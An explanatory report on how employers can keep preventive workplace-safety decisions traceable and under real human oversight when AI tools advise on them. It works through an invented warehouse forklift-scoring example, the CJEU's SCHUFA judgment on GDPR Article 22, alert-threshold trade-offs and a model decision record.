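# Decision traceability and human oversight when AI advises on workplace safety

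## Preventive decisions at work and the algorithms that advise on them

Occupational safety and health is the field of preventing injury and illness caused by work. Employers have long used inspections, accident records and the judgement of trained staff to decide what to change in a workplace. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft risk assessments, spot hazards in camera footage, rank tasks by how likely they are to hurt someone, or advise on whether a worker is fit for a job.

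In most of these uses, the software advises and a person decides. If an accident follows, inspectors, courts and the injured worker will want to establish what the software advised and on what basis, who decided and why, and what the firm then did. Traceability lets them do so. They will also ask whether the person who decided could understand the advice and reject it, which is the core of human oversight. Traceability and oversight both build on how firms made these decisions before they used algorithms.

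### Hazard, risk and the order of remedies

In a hypothetical warehouse, forklifts and people on foot share the floor. A moving forklift is a hazard, which *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) defines as a source of potential danger. Risk combines the likelihood that people come into contact with the hazard with the probability and severity of the harm. The same forklift poses a small risk in an aisle where nobody walks and a large one outside the canteen door.

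The difference between "hazard" and "risk" matters with AI, although much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. A camera can detect a forklift, but estimating the risk also requires knowing who walks there, how often, and what a collision would do to them.

A risk assessment is the exercise of finding the hazards, estimating the risks and settling what to do about them. For the last step the usual guide is NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which puts the options in five levels, best first. In the warehouse they might look like this:

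1. Elimination: move the packing tables, so that nobody needs to cross the forklift lane.
2. Substitution: replace the forklifts with slow, hand-guided pallet trucks.
3. Engineering controls: put a barrier between the lane and the walkway.
4. Administrative controls: change the traffic rules or retrain the drivers.
5. Personal protective equipment: give everyone a high-visibility vest.

According to NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2015), an infographic on the same model, the top three levels work better because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". A barrier still works when everyone is tired, but retraining depends on drivers remembering it and having time to act on it.

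A preventive decision is a choice to take, change, postpone or reject a measure meant to stop work from injuring people or making them ill. The definition includes postponing and rejecting because leaving a crossing as it is for another month can lead to an injury, just as a badly placed barrier can, and is much easier to do without writing anything down.

### The employer's duty and the people who carry it out

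The European Union's basic law on workplace safety and health is the *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), or Framework Directive 89/391, which member states implement through their own legislation. It requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". It also lists principles of prevention that overlap heavily with the hierarchy of controls: avoid risks, evaluate those that remain, combat them at source, replace the dangerous with the less dangerous, and prefer measures that protect everyone over measures that protect one person at a time. The last item on the list is "giving appropriate instructions to the workers". Employers must hold a risk assessment and decide on the protective measures.

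An employer who lacks competent staff must bring in outside experts, but under the directive the employer remains responsible. The directive was drafted in 1989 with consultants in mind and does not mention software, but the same rule presumably applies when an employer buys software for advice. Member states may limit the employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, and for exceptional events whose consequences could not have been avoided even with all due care.

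Several people share the work of prevention. The employer must designate one or more workers to handle it, and in all but small firms this is the safety manager's job. Designated workers must have the necessary capabilities, means and time, and the employer may not penalise them for what they do in that role. The directive has no separate article on supervisors, but it requires preventive measures to be built into the firm "at all hierarchical levels", and the shift supervisor is the one who sees whether drivers keep to the new route.

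An occupational physician examines workers with their particular job in mind. The European Union directive contains little detail on this. It requires health surveillance suited to the risks workers face, but leaves the arrangements to national law. It also requires employers to consider a worker's capabilities when assigning tasks.

Worker representatives have the right to see the risk assessment and accident records, propose measures, complain to the safety authority and speak to inspectors during a visit. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives on the planning and introduction of new technology, as far as it affects safety and health. This includes a camera system that scores forklift drivers, so employers should consult them before installing any cameras.

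### What the software takes in, and who gets the result

A recommendation is an AI system's output that proposes a preventive measure or ranks a risk, before anyone has acted on it. The systems that produce recommendations, or come close to doing so, differ a good deal in their inputs and the people they reach.

| Kind of system | What it takes in | What it puts out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
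| Language model | A request, often with site documents or accident reports | A draft risk assessment, procedure, training text or accident analysis | Whoever asked, usually the safety manager |
| Hazard-detecting camera | Video of the work area | Alerts, counts and scores, such as a missing helmet or a person close to a vehicle | Supervisors at once; the safety manager in summary |
| Wearable | Pulse, movement, posture, vibration, gases, location | A warning, and a record over time | The wearer, and often the employer |
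| Predictive risk score | Past accidents and near misses, inspections, maintenance data | A ranking of sites, tasks or shifts by expected harm | The safety manager and senior managers |
| Health surveillance tool | Examination results, symptoms, exposure records | A flag or suggestion about a worker's fitness for a task | The occupational physician, or in some firms a manager |
| Safety function in a machine | Signals from the machine's own sensors | A command to slow down or stop | The machine |

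Language models produce text that looks finished even when it is wrong. A February 2026 white paper from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2026) describes members who use AI to support their decisions. Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* reports the case of a safety specialist who asked an AI tool about rupture disks, which protect chemical reactors against overpressure, and got data on pressure relief valves instead. Both devices relieve pressure, but a disk bursts once and must be replaced, while a valve closes again. The specialist, who had decades of experience, caught the error immediately but worried that a junior colleague might not. Errors like this seem to have reached the shop floor. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) covers a survey in which one worker in five had witnessed an adverse outcome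 associated with such an error.

Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful classification of camera and wearable systems in *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*. They reviewed 20 research papers and, for comparison, ten commercial products, and sorted them by sensor and by when the system acts. Preventive features keep a worker in a safe state, reactive ones bring the worker back to it, and post-incident ones limit the damage after an accident. Most of the commercial products used cameras, while the research prototypes tended to combine sensors. One prototype was a T-shirt that records heart signals, breathing and movement. Its platform combines these readings with room temperature, production data and the wearer's position in the building.

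Many of these devices only warn. *Smart digital systems for improving worker safety and health* (Hess, Skoczylas and colleagues, 2024) compares nine case studies for the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. They include a headband that monitors brainwaves for signs of fatigue, sensors for hazardous gases, and a wearable that tracks vibration from hand tools. The wearable informs the worker and also sends its data to the cloud for analysis. Each warning lasts only seconds, but because the data are stored, someone can add up a month of warnings and conclude that the firm should buy different tools, which is a preventive decision to trace. Some products draw such conclusions themselves; an EU-OSHA infosheet lists "actionable recommendations" among the things smart systems can provide.

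EU-OSHA's 2022 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence for Worker Management* describes systems that could identify workers with ailments or impairments and assign them suitable tasks or schedules, and others that might infer stress or burnout from how people speak, write or move. The brief counts these as opportunities but warns that they can collect sensitive data and discriminate by age, sex or ethnicity. If the output goes straight to the scheduling software, the firm has made a decision about a worker's fitness for work, and the occupational physician may never hear of it.

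Safety functions built into machines are a borderline case for this report. When a vehicle brakes because its sensors detect a person, nobody receives a recommendation, and there would be no time to review one. People made their decision earlier, when they chose the function and set the distance at which it triggers.

All of these systems can also be hazards themselves, and the employer's risk assessment has to cover them like any other equipment. Schulte and colleagues sorted 216 publications into 14 categories of possible harm from AI at work. Stress and fatigue from intensified work appeared in 99 publications, loss of workers' autonomy and voice in 93, inappropriate monitoring and management in 60, and deterioration of skills in 35. As Schulte and colleagues caution, these counts measure how much has been published, not how much harm has occurred. The first author drew up the categories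 before the search, and none were added or removed as a result of it. Loss of skills still deserves attention, because a reviewer whose skills have faded is less likely to notice a valve where there should be a disk.

### How many employers use it

Two American surveys from 2026 give the current picture, and both need careful reading.

ASSP surveyed nearly 1,000 professionals between 6 July and 2 August and released the results on 14 October. *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026), in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, reports that 86% placed their organisations in an "exploratory" or a "transformative" phase of using AI for safety. Two thirds of that group had started within the past two years. "Transformative" means scaling up and integrating the technology. "Exploratory" means researching it or running pilots, according to EHS Today's *AI Adoption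 Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026), so the 86% includes firms that are still only researching AI. As obstacles, 74% of respondents cited limited or early-stage investment, 62% data quality, and 59% the lack of a clear owner, champion or organisational priority. The last figure is a bad sign for traceability, because a tool without an owner is unlikely to have anyone keeping its records.

The other survey, *The Safety Shift* (2026), comes from the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, and Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety-management software and so has an interest in the results. It covers 1,053 US leaders in environment, health and safety who responded in February and March. Of these, 20% described extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, and 16% pilots or exploration. Only 2% reported no use. Nearly half the sample were senior safety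 professionals, and the rest were senior operations staff, mid-level safety managers and a few IT specialists. No group of frontline workers took part. Use also varies widely by industry, and Occupational Health & Safety's *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation* (2026) describes some companies that struggle to get past basic automation.

These figures seem at odds with the judgement of Huber and colleagues, a year earlier, that industry had adopted advanced AI systems only to a limited extent beyond experimental pilots. Some of the gap may be real growth, but much of it probably depends on what counts as use. The term can cover both a manager who has a chatbot tidy up an accident report and a plant with sixty networked cameras. Occupational Health & Safety's list of uses from the ASSP survey starts with writing reports and tailoring training, and puts real-time monitoring further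 down among the "other uses". Neither survey's headline figures show how often an AI output changes what a firm does to protect people.

In the survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, only 11% of respondents had fully digital safety systems. About half had digitalised accident reporting, but only 36% had digitalised observations of how people behave at work, and 30% had digitalised permits for dangerous work. A predictive score can use only digitally recorded data, and according to the report, the processes that tend to give early signs of risk are the least digitalised.

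The other finding concerns staff. When experienced safety people retire, 44% of respondents plan to rely on automation or AI to help make up for the loss. Yet 51% named overreliance on AI at the expense of human judgement as a concern, more than named any other. (The National Safety Council's *NSC, Wolters Kluwer Enablon Report Finds Adoption of AI Growing Rapidly* (2026), a press release, puts this at 65%, which in the full report is the peak among the organisations that feel less ready for AI.)

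### Whether it prevents injuries

The International Labour Organization has estimated that occupational accidents and diseases kill up to 2.78 million people a year. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of whether AI safety tools reduce that toll. They searched for quantitative studies, published from 2018 to early 2024, that compared workers with and without a specific AI tool and measured injury, illness or death. Of 1,255 articles, they read 359 in full and found two that met their criteria. On a 23-question quality scale, they rated one study medium and the other low, and they left the low-rated study out of their synthesis.

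The remaining study is a Japanese trial with 94 engineers and office workers who had stiff necks or bad backs. For twelve weeks, a chatbot sent one group short daily exercises and answered their questions, while the other group kept to the company's usual three-minute exercise break. The share of workers with severe symptoms fell from 77% to 33% in the chatbot group and from 76% to 67% in the comparison group. The difference is large, but it is based on the workers' own ratings of their pain. The trial is also only distantly related to the decisions discussed here, because the chatbot coached individual workers rather than advising an employer on which hazard to remove.

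The review found no study of even medium quality on whether hazard-detecting cameras, risk scores or AI-drafted assessments prevent injuries. The tools may well work despite this lack of evidence. About a tenth of the studies that the reviewers rejected after full reading examined a workplace AI safety tool but didn't measure its effect on injury or illness. The search also ended before most of the adoption that the 2026 surveys describe. Jetha and colleagues concluded that it may be premature to recommend wide use. Employers have adopted the tools anyway, and for now safety depends heavily on the people who review the advice, because there is not yet a record of fewer accidents to justify trusting the software.

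### The warehouse and its software

The invented warehouse has bought such a system. It uses cameras above the floor to score every forklift crossing, which is any time a forklift drives through a spot where people also walk. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the forklift's speed and its closeness to the nearest person. There are 10,000 crossings a day, or about one every nine seconds around the clock.

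Nobody reviews the 10,000 daily scores. Once a week, the software combines them and sends the site safety manager a short list of proposed measures, such as a barrier at one crossing or retraining for the drivers on one shift. The manager accepts, amends or rejects each proposal, and two shift supervisors carry out the accepted and amended measures. An occupational physician visits once a month, and the workers have an elected safety representative. Under the EU's AI Act, as Hess and colleagues summarise it, the company that developed the software and put it on the market is the provider, and the employer that runs the warehouse is the deployer.

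By the time the manager enters the process, some 70,000 crossings have been reduced to a few lines on a screen. Unlike the software, the manager can walk over to the crossing and find, say, a stack of pallets that hides people from drivers until the last moment. The scores reflect the near misses there but contain no information about the pallets. The manager may also know that the drivers on that shift are new, or that the barrier would block a fire exit.

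In one such week, the first line is a proposal to retrain the night-shift drivers, and the fourth is a proposal to put a barrier at the loading-dock door. Retraining is cheap and quick, but it ranks near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. The manager orders the barrier, postpones the retraining until the new year and does nothing with the other lines.

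## When a recommendation becomes a decision

The manager ordered the barrier at the loading-dock door, so it is clear who made that decision. It is harder to say who decided on the items the manager left alone on the weekly list, because nobody rejected them or acted on them. To establish later who decided what, a firm needs separate terms for what the software produced, what a person chose and what happened afterward.

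Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and describe an auditable chain that links them. They present these terms as their own working vocabulary, since the field has no settled one. Workplace safety needs a few more distinctions because much of it involves warnings and actions that were not taken.

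| Term | Meaning | In the invented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number that the system gives to an event, a place or a person | One crossing gets 83 out of 100 |
| Alert | A message that a reading or score has passed a set limit | The shift supervisor's phone buzzes |
| Recommendation | An output that proposes a measure or ranks a risk | "Barrier at the loading-dock door", fourth on the list |
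| Decision | A choice to take, change, postpone or reject a measure | The manager orders the barrier |
| Action | What people or machines then do | Fitters bolt the barrier to the floor |
| Omission | A measure that nobody takes | The other lines lapse |

Not ordering a measure is also a decision if someone knew of it and had the power to order it. The manager presumably read lines two and three before line four, so not acting on them was a decision, although nobody can tell afterwards whether the manager rejected or postponed them. If the manager stopped reading at line four, nobody made a decision about line five.

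In all of this, a person makes the decision after the software has done its part, but under the leading European judgment on the subject, the score itself is already an earlier decision.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to banks and other firms. A lender received negative information from SCHUFA about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

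The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a score could itself be such a decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that it could, if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score.

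The judges split the article into three conditions, all of which must hold. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. The judges said only that scoring people is profiling, so the condition was met. They did not ask how carefully anyone at the bank had thought about the application. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and concluded that a score with such a "determining role" is itself the decision.

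They also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from either firm. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, because it would have decided nothing. The bank would have owed her one but could not have given it, because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected has not objected. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

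Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) says this was the court's first opportunity to interpret the article. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner discussed what it meant for AI systems that prepare decisions for people. The word "strongly" is the weak point, because "almost all cases" is enough but the judgment gives no figure below which a recipient is merely taking advice.

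### Fitness for work

Suppose the warehouse adds a health surveillance tool, and it flags one forklift driver as unfit to drive. The occupational physician visits monthly, and between visits the shift planner takes flagged drivers off the forklifts. If the planner and later the physician follow the flag in nearly every case, then under the reasoning in SCHUFA the flag itself counts as the decision, regardless of who signs the form.

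The effect on the driver would probably be significant enough to meet Article 22's threshold. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) discusses Dutch cases about ride-hailing drivers, in which an Amsterdam court found that automated ride allocation did not meet the threshold but automatic fines for poor performance did. Mike reasons that a missed ride doesn't change a driver's standing, whereas a fine, a downgrade or a label changes what the driver can get from then on. Losing one shift to a scheduling program resembles the missed ride, while "unfit to drive" is a label. Article 22 can also apply to simple technology. In 2019 the Finnish data protection ombudsman applied it to a lender that automatically rejected applicants based on an age limit.

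The employer's position is harder still with health data, because Article 22 allows automated decisions based on them only with explicit consent or where processing is necessary for a substantial public interest under EU or national law. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. Consent is a weak basis at work, since a driver who needs the job can hardly refuse. It is safer for the physician to make their own judgment.

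Before the SCHUFA judgment, national authorities and courts were already considering how much human involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated. Mike describes a Portuguese university that wanted software to score students' likelihood of cheating in online exams. The university argued that its professors would decide what to do about each score. The data protection authority rejected this argument in 2021 because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and might therefore routinely confirm them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court rejected Uber's claim that staff in Kraków had reviewed the automated dismissal of four drivers, because the company could not show what those staff had done. The Spanish authority found that Caixabank's decisions were not solely automated, because employees used customer profiles but exercised independent judgment on credit and prices.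 It still fined the bank €6 million for failures of transparency.

Mike also reports a stricter test from the legal scholar Sarra, under which the firm must prove that a person intervened in the individual case and that this would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, the test would disqualify a physician who examines the driver thoroughly and then agrees with the flag. A more sensible reading is that the examination must have been able to change the result. Sarra also points out that meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22, so a driver with a conscientious physician loses the article's right to contest the outcome and keeps only a narrower right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act.

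Later rulings mostly concern what people can find out. According to Mike's summary of *Dun & Bradstreet* (February 2025), the CJEU held that people must get an intelligible explanation of how a firm scores their data. If the firm pleads trade secrecy, a court or supervisory authority must weigh that claim against the person's interest in an explanation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered SCHUFA's own practice in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the bureau must explain how it weighs each type of data, that six appeal courts had set the burden of proof too high for consumers, and that Dresden must rehear four cases. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the judges also specified what applicants have to show. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when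 it hurts"), considers the judgments a dangerous turn for future cases. A driver who asks why a tool produced "unfit" would want much the same information as these borrowers.

The scope of Article 22 is still unsettled. In November 2025, an Austrian dispute over an online retailer's risk scores was on its way to the CJEU, according to Westphal's *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (2025). Germany has since created a further exception for certain scores in section 37a of its data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026. Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by the country's data protection authorities, stresses that any scoring of people still needs a legal basis in the GDPR, even where Article 22 doesn't apply. The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22, though an early Council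 draft appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had yet to settle its own.

### Why the aisle falls outside

Article 22 of the GDPR hardly applies to decisions about workplace layout, even though a badly designed aisle can kill someone, which is a more significant effect than a refused loan. The article protects a person from decisions about that person, and the GDPR's explanation of it refers to "evaluating personal aspects", such as health, reliability or performance at work. A recommendation to put a barrier at the loading-dock door affects everyone who walks there but doesn't evaluate anyone's personal aspects.

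The word "hardly" allows for mixed cases. The proposal to retrain the night-shift drivers looks like a group measure, but a night shift may have only four drivers, and the scores come from how each of them drives. If the software named the worst driver and the firm automatically withdrew that person's permission to drive, Article 22 would probably apply. Whether or not it applies, the camera footage can be personal data, in which case the rest of the GDPR covers it.

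So the best-developed legal account of when a score becomes a decision leaves out most of the measures near the top of the hierarchy of controls. Its central test is still useful for those measures, as a factual question rather than a legal one. If the manager has accepted the top line of the list in 50 of the past 52 weeks, there is reason to ask whether the ranking determines the decisions. The figure alone can't answer that, because the top line may have been right all 50 times.

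### Four hard cases

Suppose the software can also lower the forklifts' speed limit every Sunday at midnight unless the manager rejects the change. One week the manager reads the proposal, agrees and does nothing. The next week the manager is on holiday. For both weeks, the log shows that the new limit took effect and that nobody rejected it. The manager made the first decision, but the second came from whoever had decided that no response would count as approval, perhaps months earlier and without knowing what the software would propose.

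The weekly list has the opposite default, so a recommendation lapses unless someone accepts it. If the recommendation for the barrier lapses, people keep walking in front of forklifts, even though this default seems more cautious. Neither default is neutral, because whoever chooses it decides what happens to every recommendation that nobody reviews.

If the default concerned a person, such as taking a driver off the rota unless someone objects, decisions made during the holiday week would be solely automated. Mike describes a 2021 case against the delivery company Foodinho, in which the Italian data protection authority rejected the defence that the company's own staff had written the rules. Employees had set the system's parameters by hand, but nobody looked at individual cases once it was running.

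The second case is a risk assessment that a language model drafts and the manager signs unread. The manager makes only one choice, to adopt the text whatever it contains, although on paper the manager has decided on every measure in it. If the draft prescribes high-visibility vests where a barrier was possible, nobody at the firm has weighed the two options. The employer has a document, but it is doubtful that the employer has decided on protective measures, as the Framework Directive requires. Unlike the Portuguese professors, who would have had no criteria for disagreeing with their software, the warehouse manager has criteria and didn't use them. Not reading the draft is the manager's own decision, unless the employer assigned more assessments than the manager had time to read. The signature would be the same if the manager had read the draft closely and agreed, so a decision record has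 to contain more than a signature.

When nobody opens an alert, there may have been no decision to ignore it. Suppose a supervisor's phone buzzes at ten past three in the morning with a warning about a crossing, while the supervisor is helping to unload a lorry. An hour later a forklift hits someone at the same spot. If the supervisor had muted the phone to get some peace, that would count as a decision to ignore the warning. Otherwise, the failure to act was an omission. The decisions were made earlier, by the person who sent every alert to one busy supervisor and arranged for no one else to receive those that went unanswered.

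Finally, the system may never flag a hazard. Say a forklift has bent the upright of a storage rack, which could now collapse. The cameras score only crossings, so even a perfect log of their output would not show the damage. Whether this involved a decision depends on what happened to the old walking inspections. If the employer stopped them because the cameras seemed to make them unnecessary, that was a preventive decision, and the unnoticed damage is one of its results. If the inspections continued and the inspector missed the damage, the software had little to do with it.

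The software can also score a dangerous crossing but not flag it, because the score is below the alert threshold. In that case, whoever set the threshold decided in advance not to flag any crossing that scored below it.

### Who chose the threshold

Suppose 20 of the warehouse's 10,000 daily crossings are dangerous, and the software offers two alert settings. All the figures are invented.

| Per day | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
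|---|---|---|
| Dangerous crossings caught | 19 of 20 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Dangerous crossings missed | 20 − 19 = 1 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
| Alerts in all | 19 + 200 = 219 | 14 + 20 = 34 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 19 ÷ 219 = 9% | 14 ÷ 34 = 41% |

The strict setting misses 6 − 1 = 5 more dangerous crossings a day, or 1,825 a year. Most of these will end without injury, but whoever chose the strict setting decided to let them go undetected.

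In return, supervisors get 219 − 34 = 185 fewer alerts a day. If each alert takes two minutes to check, checking takes over seven hours a day on the sensitive setting and a little over one on the strict setting. The sensitive setting requires 185 ÷ 5 = 37 more checks, or 74 minutes, for each additional danger it catches. Whether that is worth it depends on how badly a forklift would injure a person at those crossings and on what else the supervisors would do with the time, rather than on any property of the software.

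The strict setting can be the right choice. The sensitive setting produces more than ten false alarms for every real one, so supervisors may stop opening its alerts. If they open a random selection of fewer than about 74% (14 ÷ 19) of them, they will on average find fewer dangers than by checking every alert from the strict setting. A weekly summary also reduces the difference between the settings, because a bad crossing produces many near misses and the strict setting would still catch some of them. This only helps if the near misses that the strict setting fails to catch are spread across locations. If all five happen at the dimly lit dock door, the strict setting may keep that door off the manager's list.

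If the vendor delivers the software on the strict setting, and the settings page offers "standard" and "high" with no error rates, the vendor has effectively chosen the setting. The employer could have changed it but had no way of knowing that five dangerous crossings a day depended on it. Mike cites a relevant argument by the legal scholar Hubková that programmers' choices in public administration software contain judgments that the official using it can't see. If the vendor states the error rates, or the employer measures them, leaving the setting unchanged becomes the employer's decision. The employer's duty under the Framework Directive applies either way, and who is responsible for an injury is a separate question.

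Vendors also have a reason to prefer the strict setting. Customers complain about false alarms but not about missed dangers that injure nobody. The strict setting even looks better on the employer's screen, because 41% of its alerts are correct instead of 9% and the six crossings it missed aren't shown.

The vendor and the employer each hold part of the knowledge, much as SCHUFA and the banks did. The vendor knows how the software calculates its scores, but its error rates come from tests at other sites. The employer has the crossings but does not know how the scores are calculated. Neither will know that the difference is five until someone watches a sample of the footage that the software did not flag.

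## What makes a preventive decision traceable

Suppose a forklift injures someone at the loading-dock door next spring, despite the new barrier. An investigator will ask why the manager chose a barrier, what the software had proposed, and which crossings led to the proposal. By then the manager may have forgotten the answers or left the firm.

A preventive decision is traceable if an investigator can establish what the software advised and on what basis, who decided what and why, and what the firm then did. An outsider should be able to do this months or years afterwards, without relying on anyone's memory. Many decisions are only partly traceable. For instance, an order form for a barrier gives a name and a date, but usually not the reason for the order.

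Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) compares how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term "traceability". In Kroll's account, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, and also how and why people created it, so that its behaviour makes sense. In the warehouse, the trail therefore includes the alert threshold as well as the scores, because somebody chose that threshold for a reason.

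Standards bodies define traceability more narrowly. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging that the European standards body CEN circulated in May 2026, defines traceability under the EU's AI Act as the ability to reconstruct from a system's automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The warehouse could fully meet that definition and still have no record of why the manager ordered a barrier.

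### Logs, transparency, explanations and reruns

A log is a system's automatic record of its own events. The warehouse log might show that the manager opened the weekly list on Monday at 9:02 and accepted line four on Tuesday at 14:10, but it would not show why the manager preferred line four to line one. A firm with no software can keep a better record if its manager writes down in a notebook what the inspector proposed, what the manager chose and why. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) similarly distinguishes traceability from ordinary logging for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages. If the agent sends a wrong message, traceability should make it possible to find the step that introduced the error.

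Transparency is openness about how a system works, which is different from traceability. Publishing the vendor's source code and error rates would not show who put off the night-shift retraining until January. A firm's decisions can also be traceable without being transparent, for example if it keeps decision records that only inspectors can see.

Explainability means that a person can understand why a system produced a particular output. A rule that scores each crossing by adding up speed and closeness is easy to explain. But if the firm deletes the speed readings every night, nobody can later establish why one crossing scored 83. A neural network that nobody can fully explain may be more traceable if the firm has saved the footage, the software version and the score.

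A system is reproducible if the same input gives the same output again. But an investigator who reruns the software on saved footage and gets 83 again still doesn't know whether the manager ever saw that number. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) warns of a related confusion in IT, between tracing a system's history and returning the system to an earlier state. Tracing only requires keeping the information about origins.

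A traceable decision can still be a bad one. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents write and people approve, uses "justifiability" to mean that the evidence available at the time warranted the step. If the record shows that the manager chose high-visibility vests over a barrier because vests were cheaper, the decision is traceable, and the investigator can use the record to criticise it.

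### A record for the barrier

A decision record links the system's log to the human decision, the reasons for it and the action taken. A record for the barrier might look like this, though all the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input data | Scores for 70,000 crossings, 28 September to 4 October 2026, of which 4,200 at the loading-dock door; one camera there offline for three hours on Thursday |
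| Model version | 4.1 |
| Threshold | Alert at 80 points (strict setting, the vendor's default) |
| Output | "Barrier at the loading-dock door", fourth of seven lines; 61 of the week's 238 alerts came from this door |
| What the reviewer saw | Seven lines, each with a one-sentence explanation (here "frequent close passes at speed"); no footage and no error rates |
| Who decided | The site safety manager, by name |
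| When | Tuesday 6 October, 14:10 |
| Options considered | Close the door to people on foot; barrier; mirror and warning light; retrain the night shift |
| Reasons | "Walked over on Monday. People step out straight into the lane and drivers can't see them coming. Can't close the door, it's the only way to the canteen. A mirror only works if people look. Barrier leaves the fire exit clear." |
| Action | Ordered 6 October; fitters installed it on 21 October |
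| Check | Shift supervisor, 22 October: in place as ordered, fire exit clear |
| Outcome | 239 alerts at the door in the four weeks to 4 October, 58 in the four weeks from 22 October; no injuries in either period |

The software can fill in the first four fields automatically. The fifth is easy to overlook because it seems to repeat the fourth, but the system may hold a great deal of information that never reaches the manager's screen and so cannot inform the decision. Software checks have the same problem. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built a chain of safety checks around a small language model. When the final check ran without the evidence gathered earlier in the chain, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

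The options field shows whether anyone considered options the software did not propose. Closing the door would have been elimination, the top level of the hierarchy of controls, but the software never proposed it. If every record in a year listed only the software's proposals, the manager probably was not looking for alternatives.

The manager should write the reasons down at the time, since anyone who explains a decision after an accident already knows how it turned out. The reasons can be short. "Can't see them coming," written about a door, is more useful to an investigator than a paragraph about the firm's commitment to safety, because someone can go to the door and check.

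The last two fields are the most likely to stay empty. The manager closes the list on Tuesday, the fitters come two weeks later, and the outcome is known a month after that. Someone has to be responsible for the record until the outcome is entered.

The lines that the manager didn't accept need entries too. Zhou and colleagues keep a Decision Trace for every check, with the responsibility, the governing policy, the evidence consulted and the outcome. This includes checks where the system let the request through, because they count that as a decision too. For the retraining, one sentence would be enough: "Postponed to January, new rota starts then." At a minute each, writing reasons for all seven lines takes seven minutes a week, but doing so for all 238 alerts would take four hours, and people would soon type "OK" instead of a reason. It seems better to keep full records for proposals and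 leave the individual alerts to the log.

The log can also record inaction. CEN's draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a system could log that an alert had gone unanswered for ten minutes. For the supervisor who was unloading a lorry at 3:10 a.m., that entry would at least distinguish an unopened alert from one that somebody read and dismissed.

### How the fields hang together

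A table of fields doesn't show which item led to which. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a vocabulary for recording these links. It describes provenance, the record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing something.

PROV has three building blocks, connected by seven core links. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent.

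| Link | What it connects | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity to an entity that it used | The weekly analysis used the scores |
| Generation | An entity to the activity that produced it | The analysis produced the recommendation |
| Communication | Two activities, one using what the other produced | The manager's review used the result of the analysis |
| Derivation | An entity to an earlier one that influenced it | The barrier order grew out of the recommendation |
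| Attribution | An entity to an agent | The order came from the manager |
| Association | An activity to an agent with a role in it | The manager carried out the review |
| Delegation | An agent to another on whose behalf it acted | The manager acted for the employer |

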